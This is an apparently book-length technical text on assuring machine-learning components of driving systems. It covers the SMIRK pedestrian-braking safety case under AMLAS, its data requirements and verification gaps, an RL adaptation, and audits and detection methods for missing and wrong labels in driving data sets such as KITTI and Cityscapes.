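The two collision-avoidance studies measured data against an ODD and targets the engineers had already chosen. Before that can happen, someone has to derive what the data must contain from the harm the system should prevent. SMIRK, a research system that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians, is one of the few public examples of the whole derivation. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published the safety case for SMIRK's machine-learning component, along with the code and data, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and the team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle.

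### From two hazards to numerical limits

SMIRK's radar tracks objects in front of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network that draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. A second network, the core of SMIRK's "safety cage", then checks whether the object resembles the training data. It compresses and reconstructs the image. Because it reconstructs unfamiliar things badly, a large error marks the object as an anomaly. SMIRK brakes only if the first network finds a pedestrian and the safety cage does not flag an anomaly.

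At a workshop, the project partners identified two hazards, each of which leads to its own chain of requirements. The first is that SMIRK might miss a pedestrian. This can be fatal, though the driver can still brake. The second is that SMIRK might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

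| Level | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| System | Brake if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | Brake only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Machine-learning component | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar reports less than 4 seconds to a collision | Reject input that does not resemble the training data |
| Numerical limit | Identify at least 93% within 80 m, and miss at most 7% within 50 m | At most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m |
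| Data (one example) | Show every type of pedestrian in the ODD | Show other objects of types that can appear in the ODD |

Another requirement applies to runs of five consecutive images, taken at ten per second. In at least 99 percent of these runs, the detector must miss the pedestrian in no more than one image. This is stricter than the 7 percent limit. A detector that missed the pedestrian in 7 percent of images, with each miss independent of the others, would miss two or more images in about 4.2 percent of runs, and the requirement allows only 1 percent. To meet it, the detector could miss the pedestrian in at most about 3.3 percent of images.

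The weak point of the chain is where the numbers come from. The 93 percent figure is taken from an illustrative example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the University of York method that the team followed. The team then confirmed by experiment that the figure was workable for SMIRK. The safety case contains no calculation deriving 93 percent from an acceptable number of injuries.

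### What the data stage must produce

AMLAS has six stages. Engineers define the scope of the safety case, turn the system's safety requirements into requirements on the model, prepare the data, train the model, have it verified independently, and test it inside the whole system. Each stage ends with a written argument, and a failure at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. The data stage has these outputs:

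| Output | What it is for | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | State what the data must contain | 20 requirements |
| Justification report | Argues that these requirements are sufficient | Formal inspection by the project partners |
| Development, internal test and verification data | Train the model, let the developers test it, and let an independent team test it | Three sets of simulated images |
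| Generation log | Records the decisions behind the data | Scripts and their settings |
| Validation results | Compare the data with the requirements | Statistics, automated checks and reviews |
| Data argument | Connects all of the above | One part of the safety case |

According to the AMLAS guidance, data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements, so this stage only has to show that the data are good enough to make a model that meets them possible.

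### Twenty data requirements

The team adapted most of its data requirements from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings and sorted them by the four properties that AMLAS uses.

| Property | Examples, paraphrased | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The camera's position and image format match the car's. An image with people in it shows exactly one person. | Code review and a manual check of a sample |
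| Completeness | Pedestrians appear at 10 to 100 m, at paces from standing still to running at 15 km/h, from all angles, and partly hidden. Some images show the effects of known system failures. | Plots of distances and of the position and shape of the boxes |
| Balance | The data represent genders and ages fairly, and include images with and without pedestrians. | Comparison with Swedish population and accident statistics |
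| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest such box. | The simulator's own labels |

Some of these requirements follow clearly from the level above. SMIRK has to locate a pedestrian to within 50 centimetres. For a person half a metre wide, a box that is 10 percent too wide adds 5 centimetres, which leaves most of the tolerance for the model's own errors. Other requirements are harder to check, such as the one for "different levels of occlusion", which doesn't specify how many levels.

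Vague requirements of this kind were a common complaint among ten practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023). Most of the ten worked for car and telecommunications companies, and six said they lacked requirements on the variety of the data or criteria for its completeness. One recalled an instruction to collect data in varying weather and asked, "What does that mean?" Another said that a requirement for images to contain a road did not specify what kind. SMIRK's first data requirement, that every image show a road from a vehicle's perspective, has the same problem, although a separate requirement ties the road to the ODD.

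Heyn and colleagues attributed part of the difficulty to companies' habit of selecting data by experience and experiment without documenting how they did it. Five interviewees also found no suitable guidance in the safety standards their companies used. One explained that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but only a development process for software.

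Railway and aerospace engineers were already working on the problem. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2021) had contributors from the French railway company SNCF and from Safran, Thales and Continental. Engineers following the process that accompanies the standard write a specification for a data set and then verify the data against it. The contributors tried this process on a system that recognises railway signals. Like AMLAS, it treats a data set as an engineered product with its own specification, but AMLAS also explicitly links that specification to a hazard.

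General checklists don't link data requirements to a system's specific hazards. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems*, for instance, gives completeness and accuracy high importance in every project. SMIRK's engineers would check their labels if they followed it, but they would know to collect images of traffic cones only by considering the ghost-braking hazard.

### Eight figures on a simulated road

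The safety case covers a narrow ODD. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road with clear markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

The team generated all of its data with scripts. Each of eight human figures went through 616 scenarios. The 560 scenarios in which the figure crossed the road covered every combination of four speeds, seven angles, ten starting distances and two sides of the road. In the other 56, the figure walked or ran towards the car or away from it. Five basic shapes, representing non-pedestrian objects, crossed the road in 20 scenarios each. The simulated car stood still and took ten images per second, and the simulator marked which pixels belonged to the pedestrian.

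| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The scripts do not meet all the requirements. Every scripted pedestrian moves at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second, so none stands still, although stationary pedestrians are required and the team notes that some detection systems struggle with them. The team cited the variety of box shapes as evidence that it had covered all paces, but that variety cannot show that stationary pedestrians are missing. None of the scripted variations simulates a system failure either.

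The largest gap results from how the data were split. The team's traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement on the model to requirements on the data, ties the 7 percent limit on missed pedestrians to just one data requirement, that the data show every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The eight pedestrian figures together meet this requirement, but the development data contain only three of them and no children. The balance check missed this because it compared the whole collection, with 12.5 percent children, 50 percent men and 37.5 percent women, with Swedish accident statistics. AMLAS, however, calls for evidence that each of the three data sets meets the requirements.

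The team deliberately used different figures for training and testing, because the images vary so little that a figure appearing in both would have made the test too easy. Only one of the eight figures was a child, so using it for training would have left no unseen child for the test. Completeness and independence therefore conflicted, and the team chose independence.

Even so, the three sets are not fully independent, because every pedestrian figure appears in the same 616 scenarios, on the same kind of road and in the same weather. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) lists data taken exclusively from identical environments as a common violation of independence. SMIRK's verification data therefore test the detector on new people but not in a new place.

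### The construction worker whom the cage rejected

Engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the model tested it on 208,884 verification images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
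| Runs of five images with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

In the first two rows, the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. This makes the first row look slightly worse than it should and the second slightly better. Of the images that show a pedestrian, SMIRK with the cage on identified 98.0 percent within 80 metres and missed 3.4 percent within 50 metres.

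The verification team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but it failed the one in the last row. That requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of runs, and SMIRK had them in 2.3 percent. The team's results table used a limit of 3 percent instead.

The detector meets the limit on false detections only with the cage. The team set the detector's confidence threshold on development images, where cylinders were the only objects other than people. On the internal test data, with unfamiliar cones and spheres, the detector exceeded the limit fourfold. The cage then rejected all the shapes.

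The cage also rejected people, turning 2,762 correct detections into misses, all within 50 metres. The published results by type of pedestrian show that 2,546 of these, or 92 percent, were images of the construction worker. Each of the three pedestrian types supplied about a third of the 87,012 pedestrian images within 50 metres, so the cage rejected nearly 9 percent of the images of the worker at that range. That is above the 7 percent limit, but it does not show in the average over all three types, which is 3.4 percent. Borg and colleagues name children as the most difficult group, and the worker does not appear in their published log of erroneous behaviour.

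A likely cause is that the cage was trained on images of three adults in ordinary clothes, and the worker looked different enough to count as an anomaly. If so, the failure stems from the data requirement that the development data did not meet. Such a failure matters more than a missed image usually would, because SMIRK continues to treat an object as an anomaly once the cage has rejected it. A single wrong rejection can prevent SMIRK from braking for that person at all. In the four full-system tests with the worker, SMIRK did brake.

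Although the training data contained no children, the detector identified the child in 99.4 percent of the images of children within 80 metres. Engineers may therefore be unable to predict which gaps in the training data will cause a failure.

The team also ran complete driving scenarios, 25 of them with a pedestrian. SMIRK started to brake in all 25, including three with a stationary pedestrian, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting her. SMIRK still passed the test because the requirement is only that it start to brake.

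Contrary to the safety case, these 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair of conditions. The six figures and five walking directions in the plan already make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. The published list contains 21 of the 30. Only one scenario has someone coming straight towards the car, and it is the one that ended in the collision at nearly full speed.

### Who decides that the requirements are sufficient

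In SMIRK, the people who wrote the data requirements and the people who approved them belonged to the same project. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the document separately, compared their findings at a meeting, and later checked the corrections. The team also used the overlap between the reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained. In the simplest version of this method, if one reviewer finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two have found 14 different faults, so about one remains. The estimate works only for faults that a reviewer has some chance of noticing, because a missing condition that everyone overlooks doesn't affect the overlap.

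The review also takes as given that the safety requirements assigned to the machine-learning component are correct. AMLAS states this assumption explicitly and leaves the proof to the wider safety process. The road-vehicle standard ISO/PAS 8800 does much the same. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the standard for assuming that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this has not been done for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request. SMIRK is a much simpler driver-assistance system, but its 93 percent figure is not derived from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle either.

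ISO/PAS 8800 fills part of the gap that the interviewees described. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm explain how to apply it to data sets. Engineers map every safety requirement on the AI system and every aspect of the ODD to data requirements. They then go through a list of properties, including accuracy, completeness, independence, traceability and integrity, and add any missing requirements. They repeat the safety analysis while they specify, design and build the data set, because each step can reveal new deficiencies. After release, they keep monitoring and updating the data.

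The standard also distinguishes verification, which checks whether the data set meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it serves its purpose in realistic scenarios. For SMIRK, verifying the development set on its own would have shown that it contained no construction worker, but validation would have been needed to show how the omission affected the cage.

One of the paper's examples of an incomplete data set has few images of obstacles at close range. SMIRK's data had this gap, and the cage could not reliably tell cylinders from people at that range. The team responded by changing the system's design to switch the cage off for objects less than 10 metres away.

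### What simulated images can support

Scripts can place a person at every chosen distance and angle, including in situations too dangerous to film. Anyone can generate the same images again, without drawing bounding boxes by hand. These images provide better evidence than most road recordings could of whether the detector's accuracy falls with distance or angle.

Labels from a simulator are exact but can be unsuitable. In one published example, a single pixel below a pedestrian's visible arm probably made the labelled box much taller. The detector drew a smaller box around the clearly visible part, and the test counted it as a false detection because the two boxes overlapped too little. The next section covers other kinds of label error, which occur in real driving data.

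Simulated data are weakest as evidence about ghost braking. Cameras on a real road record animals, signs, shadows and rubbish without anyone planning for them, whereas SMIRK's simulator contains only what a script puts there. Borg and colleagues say they included the requirement for images without pedestrians mainly to match earlier work and to pre-empt questions from safety assessors. The requirement is absent from the traceability matrix. Experiments then showed that adding images of cylinders was essential for the detector to distinguish people from shapes. Borg and colleagues conclude that it is an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data. Their evidence on ghost braking covers five geometric shapes, all with the same simplified radar signature.

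The data are also relevant partly by definition, because the team took the types of pedestrian in the ODD from the simulator's catalogue of objects rather than from observations of traffic. The data match the ODD for the same reason that recorded flights match an ODD derived from those flights. To extend the claim to a real car, engineers would have to show that the differences between the simulator and the road don't matter for safety. AMLAS calls for this and suggests that the simulator may need its own approval. The choice of simulator also matters, since the SMIRK researchers found in earlier work that very similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in two simulators.

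### When the agent produces its own training data

Reinforcement learning has no fixed data set to specify. A program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns which actions lead to more of it. Its training data are the situations it encounters as it acts. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning and called the result AMLAS-RL.

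They kept the four data properties but applied them mostly to the simulator. The simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and give the agent the same kind of input as the real sensors (relevance). Balance depends on how training makes the agent explore and revisit situations. They replaced the three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification.

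The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and limit its time in unsafe zones. In training, the simulator placed everything at random. The verification team tested the vehicle from random starting positions and from positions close to the obstacle.

| Requirement | Limit | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
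| Reaches the goal | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | at most 20 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Hits the obstacle | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Near the obstacle, the vehicle missed two of the three limits, and Imrie and colleagues advise revising the plans. The first row is weak evidence either way. With 250 trials, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so 57.6 percent is compatible with a true rate above 60. Likewise, 60.8 percent in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate below 60. The second row has a more serious problem, because the original requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the team compared that limit with an average. An average of 15.5 steps can include many missions that last well over 20.

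Random placement probably contributes to the poorer results, since few training runs would start right beside the obstacle. The reward also contributes, because an agent that loses points for every collision learns to keep its distance and then produces less data about what to do when it is already too close. The aircraft simulations had a similar gap because collision avoidance worked. In AMLAS-RL, engineers write the data requirements in the third stage but design the reward in the fourth, so a change to the reward can undo the balance the training plan was meant to provide. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap between the two stages to future work.

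## Driving data sets: finding missing and wrong labels

SMIRK's simulator marked every pedestrian automatically. In images from real roads, people have to find each object and draw a box around it, and they overlook some. The computer-vision company Roboflow (2020) checked by hand all 15,000 images in a data set from the online school Udacity. Thousands of students were using the data set to build an open-source self-driving car. Roboflow found problems in 4,986 images, or 33 percent. Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no box, and 217 images had no labels although they showed vehicles, pedestrians or street lights. Some boxes were empty, duplicated or far too large. The images show Mountain View and neighbouring cities in daylight, according to VentureBeat, so darkness does not explain the omissions.

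Professional labelling firms make the same mistakes. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) searched 46 scenes that such a firm had labelled for the ride-hailing company Lyft. They found errors in 32 scenes, including an unlabelled truck within 25 metres of the car. They stopped counting the missing boxes because there were so many, but did a full count for one 15-second scene from their own organisation's data, where the labellers had missed 24 objects entirely.

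### How many labels are missing now

Much of the recent auditing concerns KITTI, a set of German street scenes from 2012 that researchers still use as a benchmark. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel all 7,481 of its labelled images. Annotators first marked every possible object with a point, then drew boxes, and at least 11 people chose a class for each box. The audit found 22,710 objects that had no original label, compared with 39,597 original boxes.

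Many of these omissions were deliberate. KITTI's labellers had marked some regions "don't care" and left the objects in them unlabelled. The count therefore depends heavily on which objects should have a label:

| Objects that should have a label | Missing boxes | Relative to the original boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All visible objects | 22,710 | 57.4% |
| Only those outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 | 16.8% |
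| Also at least 25 pixels high | 1,865 | 4.7% |
| Also at least 40 pixels high, with at least 80% of annotators' votes for the class | 397 | 1.0% |

A person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at about 31 metres in images from KITTI's camera, which has a focal length of about 720 pixels. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 2.2 seconds. SMIRK has to identify pedestrians up to four seconds ahead, so the 1.0 percent in the last row would be weak evidence about the quality of labels for such a system. An audit needs a data requirement that states which objects must have a label, because the error rate can vary widely with which objects are counted.

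An earlier audit of pedestrian labels by much the same team, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), examined 1,497 KITTI images with 896 labelled pedestrians. Outside the "don't care" regions, it found 228 more pedestrians who were at least 25 pixels high and had no box, and 156 with badly placed boxes. The paper reports that at least 18 percent of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, but its strictest criteria give a lower figure, 12.6 percent, by the same formula. Only a third of the errors under those criteria are pedestrians with no box.

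Other checks of KITTI give very different totals. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) relabelled 97 images by hand, which raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955. *AutoVDC* (2025) used vision-language models, which process images and text together, and reports 39 genuinely wrong labels. Its examples are misplaced boxes, boxes around hidden objects and wrong classes, which are all errors in existing boxes. In *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), 589 of 655 detected mislabels belonged to the "don't care" class. A low count from an automatic check is therefore weak evidence that few objects are missing.

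Cityscapes, another set of German street scenes, has more complete labels. When three experts searched 500 of its images for the 2026 audit, the original labels lacked 11.1 percent of the visible objects, compared with 41.5 percent for KITTI, including "don't care" regions. Even the new labels lacked 3.8 percent in Cityscapes and 11.6 percent in KITTI, because objects that nobody marked with a point in the first stage did not go on to the later stages.

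Newer data sets also have boxes that are misplaced because objects move while the sensor is scanning. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, typically takes a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time. Each box should show where the object was at one reference moment. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found that many boxes in ten sequences each from Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes instead fit laser points from slightly earlier or later. They estimated a physically possible path for each object and moved its boxes onto that path. The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres away from the corrected ones, mostly along the direction of travel. The error grew with speed but not with distance, so boxes for nearby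 vehicles were as unreliable as those for distant ones. The Argoverse sequences were the ten with the fastest traffic, so the average error over the whole data set is probably smaller.

### How a missing box trains a detector

A detector proposes regions of an image and gives each a score s, its estimated probability that the region contains an object such as a pedestrian. A region's overlap with a labelled box, or intersection over union, is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. During training, a region usually counts as a pedestrian if this overlap is greater than 0.5, and as background otherwise. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (Wu, Bodla and colleagues, 2018) points out that a region around an unlabelled object therefore counts as background.

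With the usual logarithmic loss, the penalty for a background region with score s is −ln(1 − s). An unlabelled pedestrian counts as background, so a detector that gives the pedestrian a score of 0.9 receives a penalty of 2.30, while a score of 0.1 brings a penalty of 0.11. Training adjusts the detector to reduce the penalty, which teaches it to ignore people who look like that pedestrian.

How much harm this does depends on which pedestrians lack a box. Suppose labellers missed a fraction m of a group of pedestrians who look alike to the detector. The average loss for the group is

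−(1 − m) × ln(s) − m × ln(1 − s),

which is smallest at s = 1 − m. If the labellers miss 8 percent of all pedestrians at random, the scores settle near 0.92, and a system that brakes at any score above 0.5 still brakes for everyone. But suppose the same 8 percent all belong to the tenth of pedestrians who are far away. The labellers have then missed 80 percent of the distant pedestrians, whose scores settle near 0.2, and the system brakes for none of them. A real detector also learns about distant people from nearby ones, so the effect would be less extreme.

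### Experiments with random and systematic errors

Wu and colleagues removed boxes at random from Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and trained a detector on what was left. They also trained it without the regions around the removed boxes, so that it had fewer examples but was not wrongly penalized for detecting the objects in them. The table gives mean average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects and ranks them above its false alarms.

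| Boxes removed | Ordinary training | Without the wrong penalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | – |
| 30% | 76.8 | 79.3 |
| 40% | 74.6 | 77.5 |
| 50% | 69.1 | 74.5 |

With 30 percent of the boxes removed, precision fell by 4.5 points, about 2.0 from having fewer examples and 2.5 from the wrong penalties. The detector still ranked objects above background but gave them lower scores, as the formula predicts. Average precision depends on the ranking, so it barely reflects the lower scores. An emergency brake with a fixed threshold would respond to fewer people, and Wu and colleagues advise developers to set the threshold again for each class.

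*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) reports similar experiments with pedestrians in driving images. Its measure is the miss rate averaged over several permitted false-alarm rates.

| Training labels | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% |
| Only 75% of the training samples | 10.0% |
| 25% of boxes deleted at random | 11.7% |
| False boxes added on things that resemble pedestrians (10% of the number of pedestrians) | 12.7% |

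Randomly placed false boxes made little difference. False boxes on pedestrian-like objects did more harm than randomly deleting a quarter of all boxes, because the detector learned a consistent mistake from them. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) uses the term "systematic noise" for labels that swap similar-looking classes, and describes this noise as particularly relevant to automated labelling.

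Labellers' real errors are unlikely to be random either, since small and half-hidden objects are easier to overlook. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018) corrected the training labels of KAIST, a set of road scenes recorded with colour and thermal cameras, and its detector's miss rate fell from 11.63 to 7.45 percent. None of these experiments compares random with systematic omissions at the same rate, so the contrast between the two 8-percent cases above remains a prediction.

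### Two annotators and an agreement score

The simplest way to find errors is to have two people label the same images separately and compare the results. Suppose one person draws 90 boxes, the other draws 85, and 80 pairs overlap by more than 0.5. Their agreement is 2 × 80 / (90 + 85), or 91 percent. A third person then decides about the 15 unmatched boxes.

The percentage of matched boxes to which the two people give the same class can overstate their agreement, because some of it happens by chance. If each person labels 90 out of 100 boxes as pedestrians and the rest as cyclists, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. If they agree on 94 boxes, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67.

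Double annotation cannot reveal an object that both annotators overlook. If each independently overlooks 10 percent of objects, both miss only 1 percent, but if each overlooks 60 percent of distant pedestrians, both miss at least 36 percent of them. The second annotator should not see the first one's answer. In the 2026 audit, showing annotators a proposed class raised that class's share of the votes by about 6 percentage points on Cityscapes but had no such effect on KITTI.

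In the 2025 audit, the full relabelling procedure took about 229 seconds of work per box, compared with about 44 seconds for one person to draw a box. Procedures that took less work introduced more label errors than they removed.

### Ranking by training loss

Developers can also use a model to choose which labels people should review. The team mentioned earlier does this when it relabels driving sequences with an unusually high loss. Single boxes and regions can also be ranked by loss. For example, if the model detects an unlabelled pedestrian with a score of 0.92, the loss is 2.5 and the pedestrian goes near the top of the list. A simpler method is to sort all detections without a matching label by the detector's score.

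Penquitt and colleagues tested such methods on the real errors from their 2026 audit. ObjectLab, also in the table, looks for overlooked objects, badly placed boxes and swapped classes.

| Method | KITTI: errors found | KITTI: correct flags | Cityscapes: errors found | Cityscapes: correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every detection without a matching label | 99.99% | 1.8% | 99.6% | 1.5% |
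| Review those with the highest scores | 62% | 57% | 44% | 28% |
| Training loss | 25% | 21% | 41% | 19% |
| ObjectLab | 34% | 41% | 39% | 24% |

Reviewing every unmatched detection finds nearly all the errors, but on Cityscapes a reviewer must check about 67 boxes for each error found. The practical methods miss between 38 and 75 percent of the errors. The training-loss method used a different detector from the others, which may explain part of its poor result.

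These methods had looked better in earlier tests with artificial errors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a network on deliberately damaged labels. It reports that the network outperforms existing methods on both simulated and real errors, but the network can only learn to recognise the kinds of damage that its developers simulated.

### Confident learning

Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published confident learning in 2021 as a way to find wrong classes. It has three steps:

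1. Train the model on one part of the data and predict the classes of the rest, rotating the parts until every item has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over all items with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag an item if the probability of a different class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, use the most probable one.

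In this invented example, the threshold for pedestrians is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.35) / 4 = 0.70, and the threshold for cyclists is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.55 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.60.

| Box | Label | Probability of pedestrian | Probability of cyclist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.10 | Label supported |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 0.80 | 0.20 | Label supported |
| 3 | Pedestrian | 0.75 | 0.25 | Label supported |
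| 4 | Pedestrian | 0.35 | 0.65 | Flagged as a likely cyclist |
| 5 | Cyclist | 0.10 | 0.90 | Label supported |
| 6 | Cyclist | 0.30 | 0.70 | Label supported |
| 7 | Cyclist | 0.45 | 0.55 | Undecided |
| 8 | Cyclist | 0.75 | 0.25 | Flagged as a likely pedestrian |

The separate thresholds allow for a model that generally gives cyclists lower confidence scores. A threshold of 0.70 for both classes would have let box 4 pass.

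Confident learning assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the true class. In driving data it also depends on the object's size, its distance and whether something blocks it from view. The basic method checks existing labels, so it can find a wrong class but not a missing box. Wrong classes are the rarest kind of error in these data sets. The 2026 audit found 85 in Cityscapes, compared with 5,249 missing boxes. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) adapts the method to object detection so that it also covers missing and misplaced boxes.

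### Consistency across time and sensors

Driving data come as sequences, usually from several sensors, and a real object does not vanish for one frame or double in size. Kang and colleagues' method, learned observation assertions, uses this consistency. A detector first draws boxes around objects in the lidar data. The software links these boxes to the human labels in the same frame and to overlapping boxes in neighbouring frames, which gives a track for each object. It learns from existing labels how common each volume and speed is for each class. It then discards every track that contains a human label and ranks the rest by plausibility.

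In Kang and colleagues' example, a detector found an unlabelled truck in two frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. If the learned distributions give these values 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the track's score is

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17.

A reviewer starts with the highest scores. In Lyft's data, 69 percent of the top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with at most 39 percent for hand-written consistency rules. In the scene with 24 missed objects, the method found 18. With so few objects, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 88 percent. The method also found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second, that the organisation's first audit had missed.

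In their tests, Kang and colleagues dropped tracks with only one or two detections, so objects that appear briefly stay unlabelled. Unusual objects also rank lower. For example, a person pushing a wide cart has an uncommon volume, so the track gets a low score, although a detector most needs extra examples of such cases.

Comparing boxes with the laser points, as Justo Miro and colleagues do, can reveal misplaced boxes, but it requires a capture time for every point, which most public data sets lack. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) lists badly synchronised sensors as a cause of label errors, so if two sensors disagree, the fault may be in the recording rather than the label.

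### When the checker has the same blind spots

The main objection to model-based checks is that they are circular, a problem practitioners described to Gopinath and colleagues. One participant called it "model as an assessor, model as a judge". Gopinath and colleagues write that the question "Is my data good?" becomes "Is my checker's data good?", because the checking model also depends on the data it was trained on.

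In the example with the distant pedestrians, the detector is trained on labels that omit 80 percent of them, and it gives them all a score of about 0.2. A distant pedestrian without a box then has a loss of 0.22, while one with a correct box has a loss of 1.61. A reviewer who checks the labels with the highest loss therefore sees the correct ones and not the errors. If the reviewer is in doubt and deletes some of the correct boxes, the next model will be worse.

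In their guide to ISO/PAS 8800, Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel" in which developers relabel flagged cases, retrain the model and redeploy it. They expect this loop to steadily improve the model and the data, but it can only correct errors it flags. The problem is worse when models both produce and check the labels. One of Gopinath and colleagues' participants described "an infinite loop of models training on their own data", with no link to an external truth.

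It helps to check labels with a detector that was not fine-tuned on the data set being checked. In the 2025 audit, two conventional detectors could propose at most 186 and 260 of the 330 pedestrians with missing or misplaced boxes. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that takes class names as text and was not fine-tuned on KITTI, produced the near-complete result in the first row of the table of methods above. However, about 98 percent of its unmatched detections were false alarms.

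The practitioners want to keep people involved. One said that "we cannot automate everything" and wanted a human "check and balance". Another described lane markings that labellers had misplaced in lidar data. No script could detect these errors, and there were too many markings to check them all by hand, so people have to check samples.

### How large a human check has to be

The sample must be random, and it must consist of whole images because a missing box does not appear in a list of boxes. Its size depends on the claim it has to support. Suppose a team wants to show that labellers missed fewer than 1 percent of pedestrians. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no missing box among n pedestrians would be 0.99ⁿ. That chance falls below 5 percent at n = 299, so 299 pedestrians without an omission support the claim with 95 percent confidence. For a limit of 5 percent,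 59 pedestrians without an omission are enough.

To estimate a rate r to within a margin e, the team needs about

n = 3.84 × r × (1 − r) / e²

objects. For a rate near 5 percent and a margin of one percentage point, that is 1,825.

These formulas treat every object as independent, but a labeller who overlooks one car in a parked row often overlooks its neighbours. With ten objects per image and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the team must multiply the sample by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which gives about 3,470 objects in 347 images. The published margin of 1.3 points for KITTI's missing objects matches the formula for independent objects, so the real margin is probably wider. Frames from the same video are even more alike, so the images should come from as many different drives as possible.

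An overall sample can also hide a condition in which labeling errors are common. To support the 1 percent claim for each of the yard camera's 27 combinations of conditions, reviewers need a sample of 299 pedestrians from each, or 8,073 in total. They can only sample this way for conditions that someone has recorded, so they can still miss a subgroup with many errors if it depends on an unrecorded condition.

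In the 2025 audit, Penquitt and colleagues checked their new labels on 200 images and estimated that about 0.5 percent of pedestrians were missing. At roughly one pedestrian per image, that estimate rests on a single missed person, and with a sample this small the true rate could be above 2 percent.

Reviewers overlook objects too. The team can measure this by secretly deleting some correct boxes from the sample and counting how many the reviewers restore. If they restore two thirds, an observed error rate of 1 percent suggests a true rate of 1.5 percent. Some of the deleted boxes must mark difficult objects, or the test will overestimate how many missing boxes the reviewers catch.

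### Why errors in test labels are a separate danger

A detector can learn well despite some random errors in its training labels. But *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns that errors in test labels can make a network look better or worse than it is, which can lead developers to choose the wrong network.

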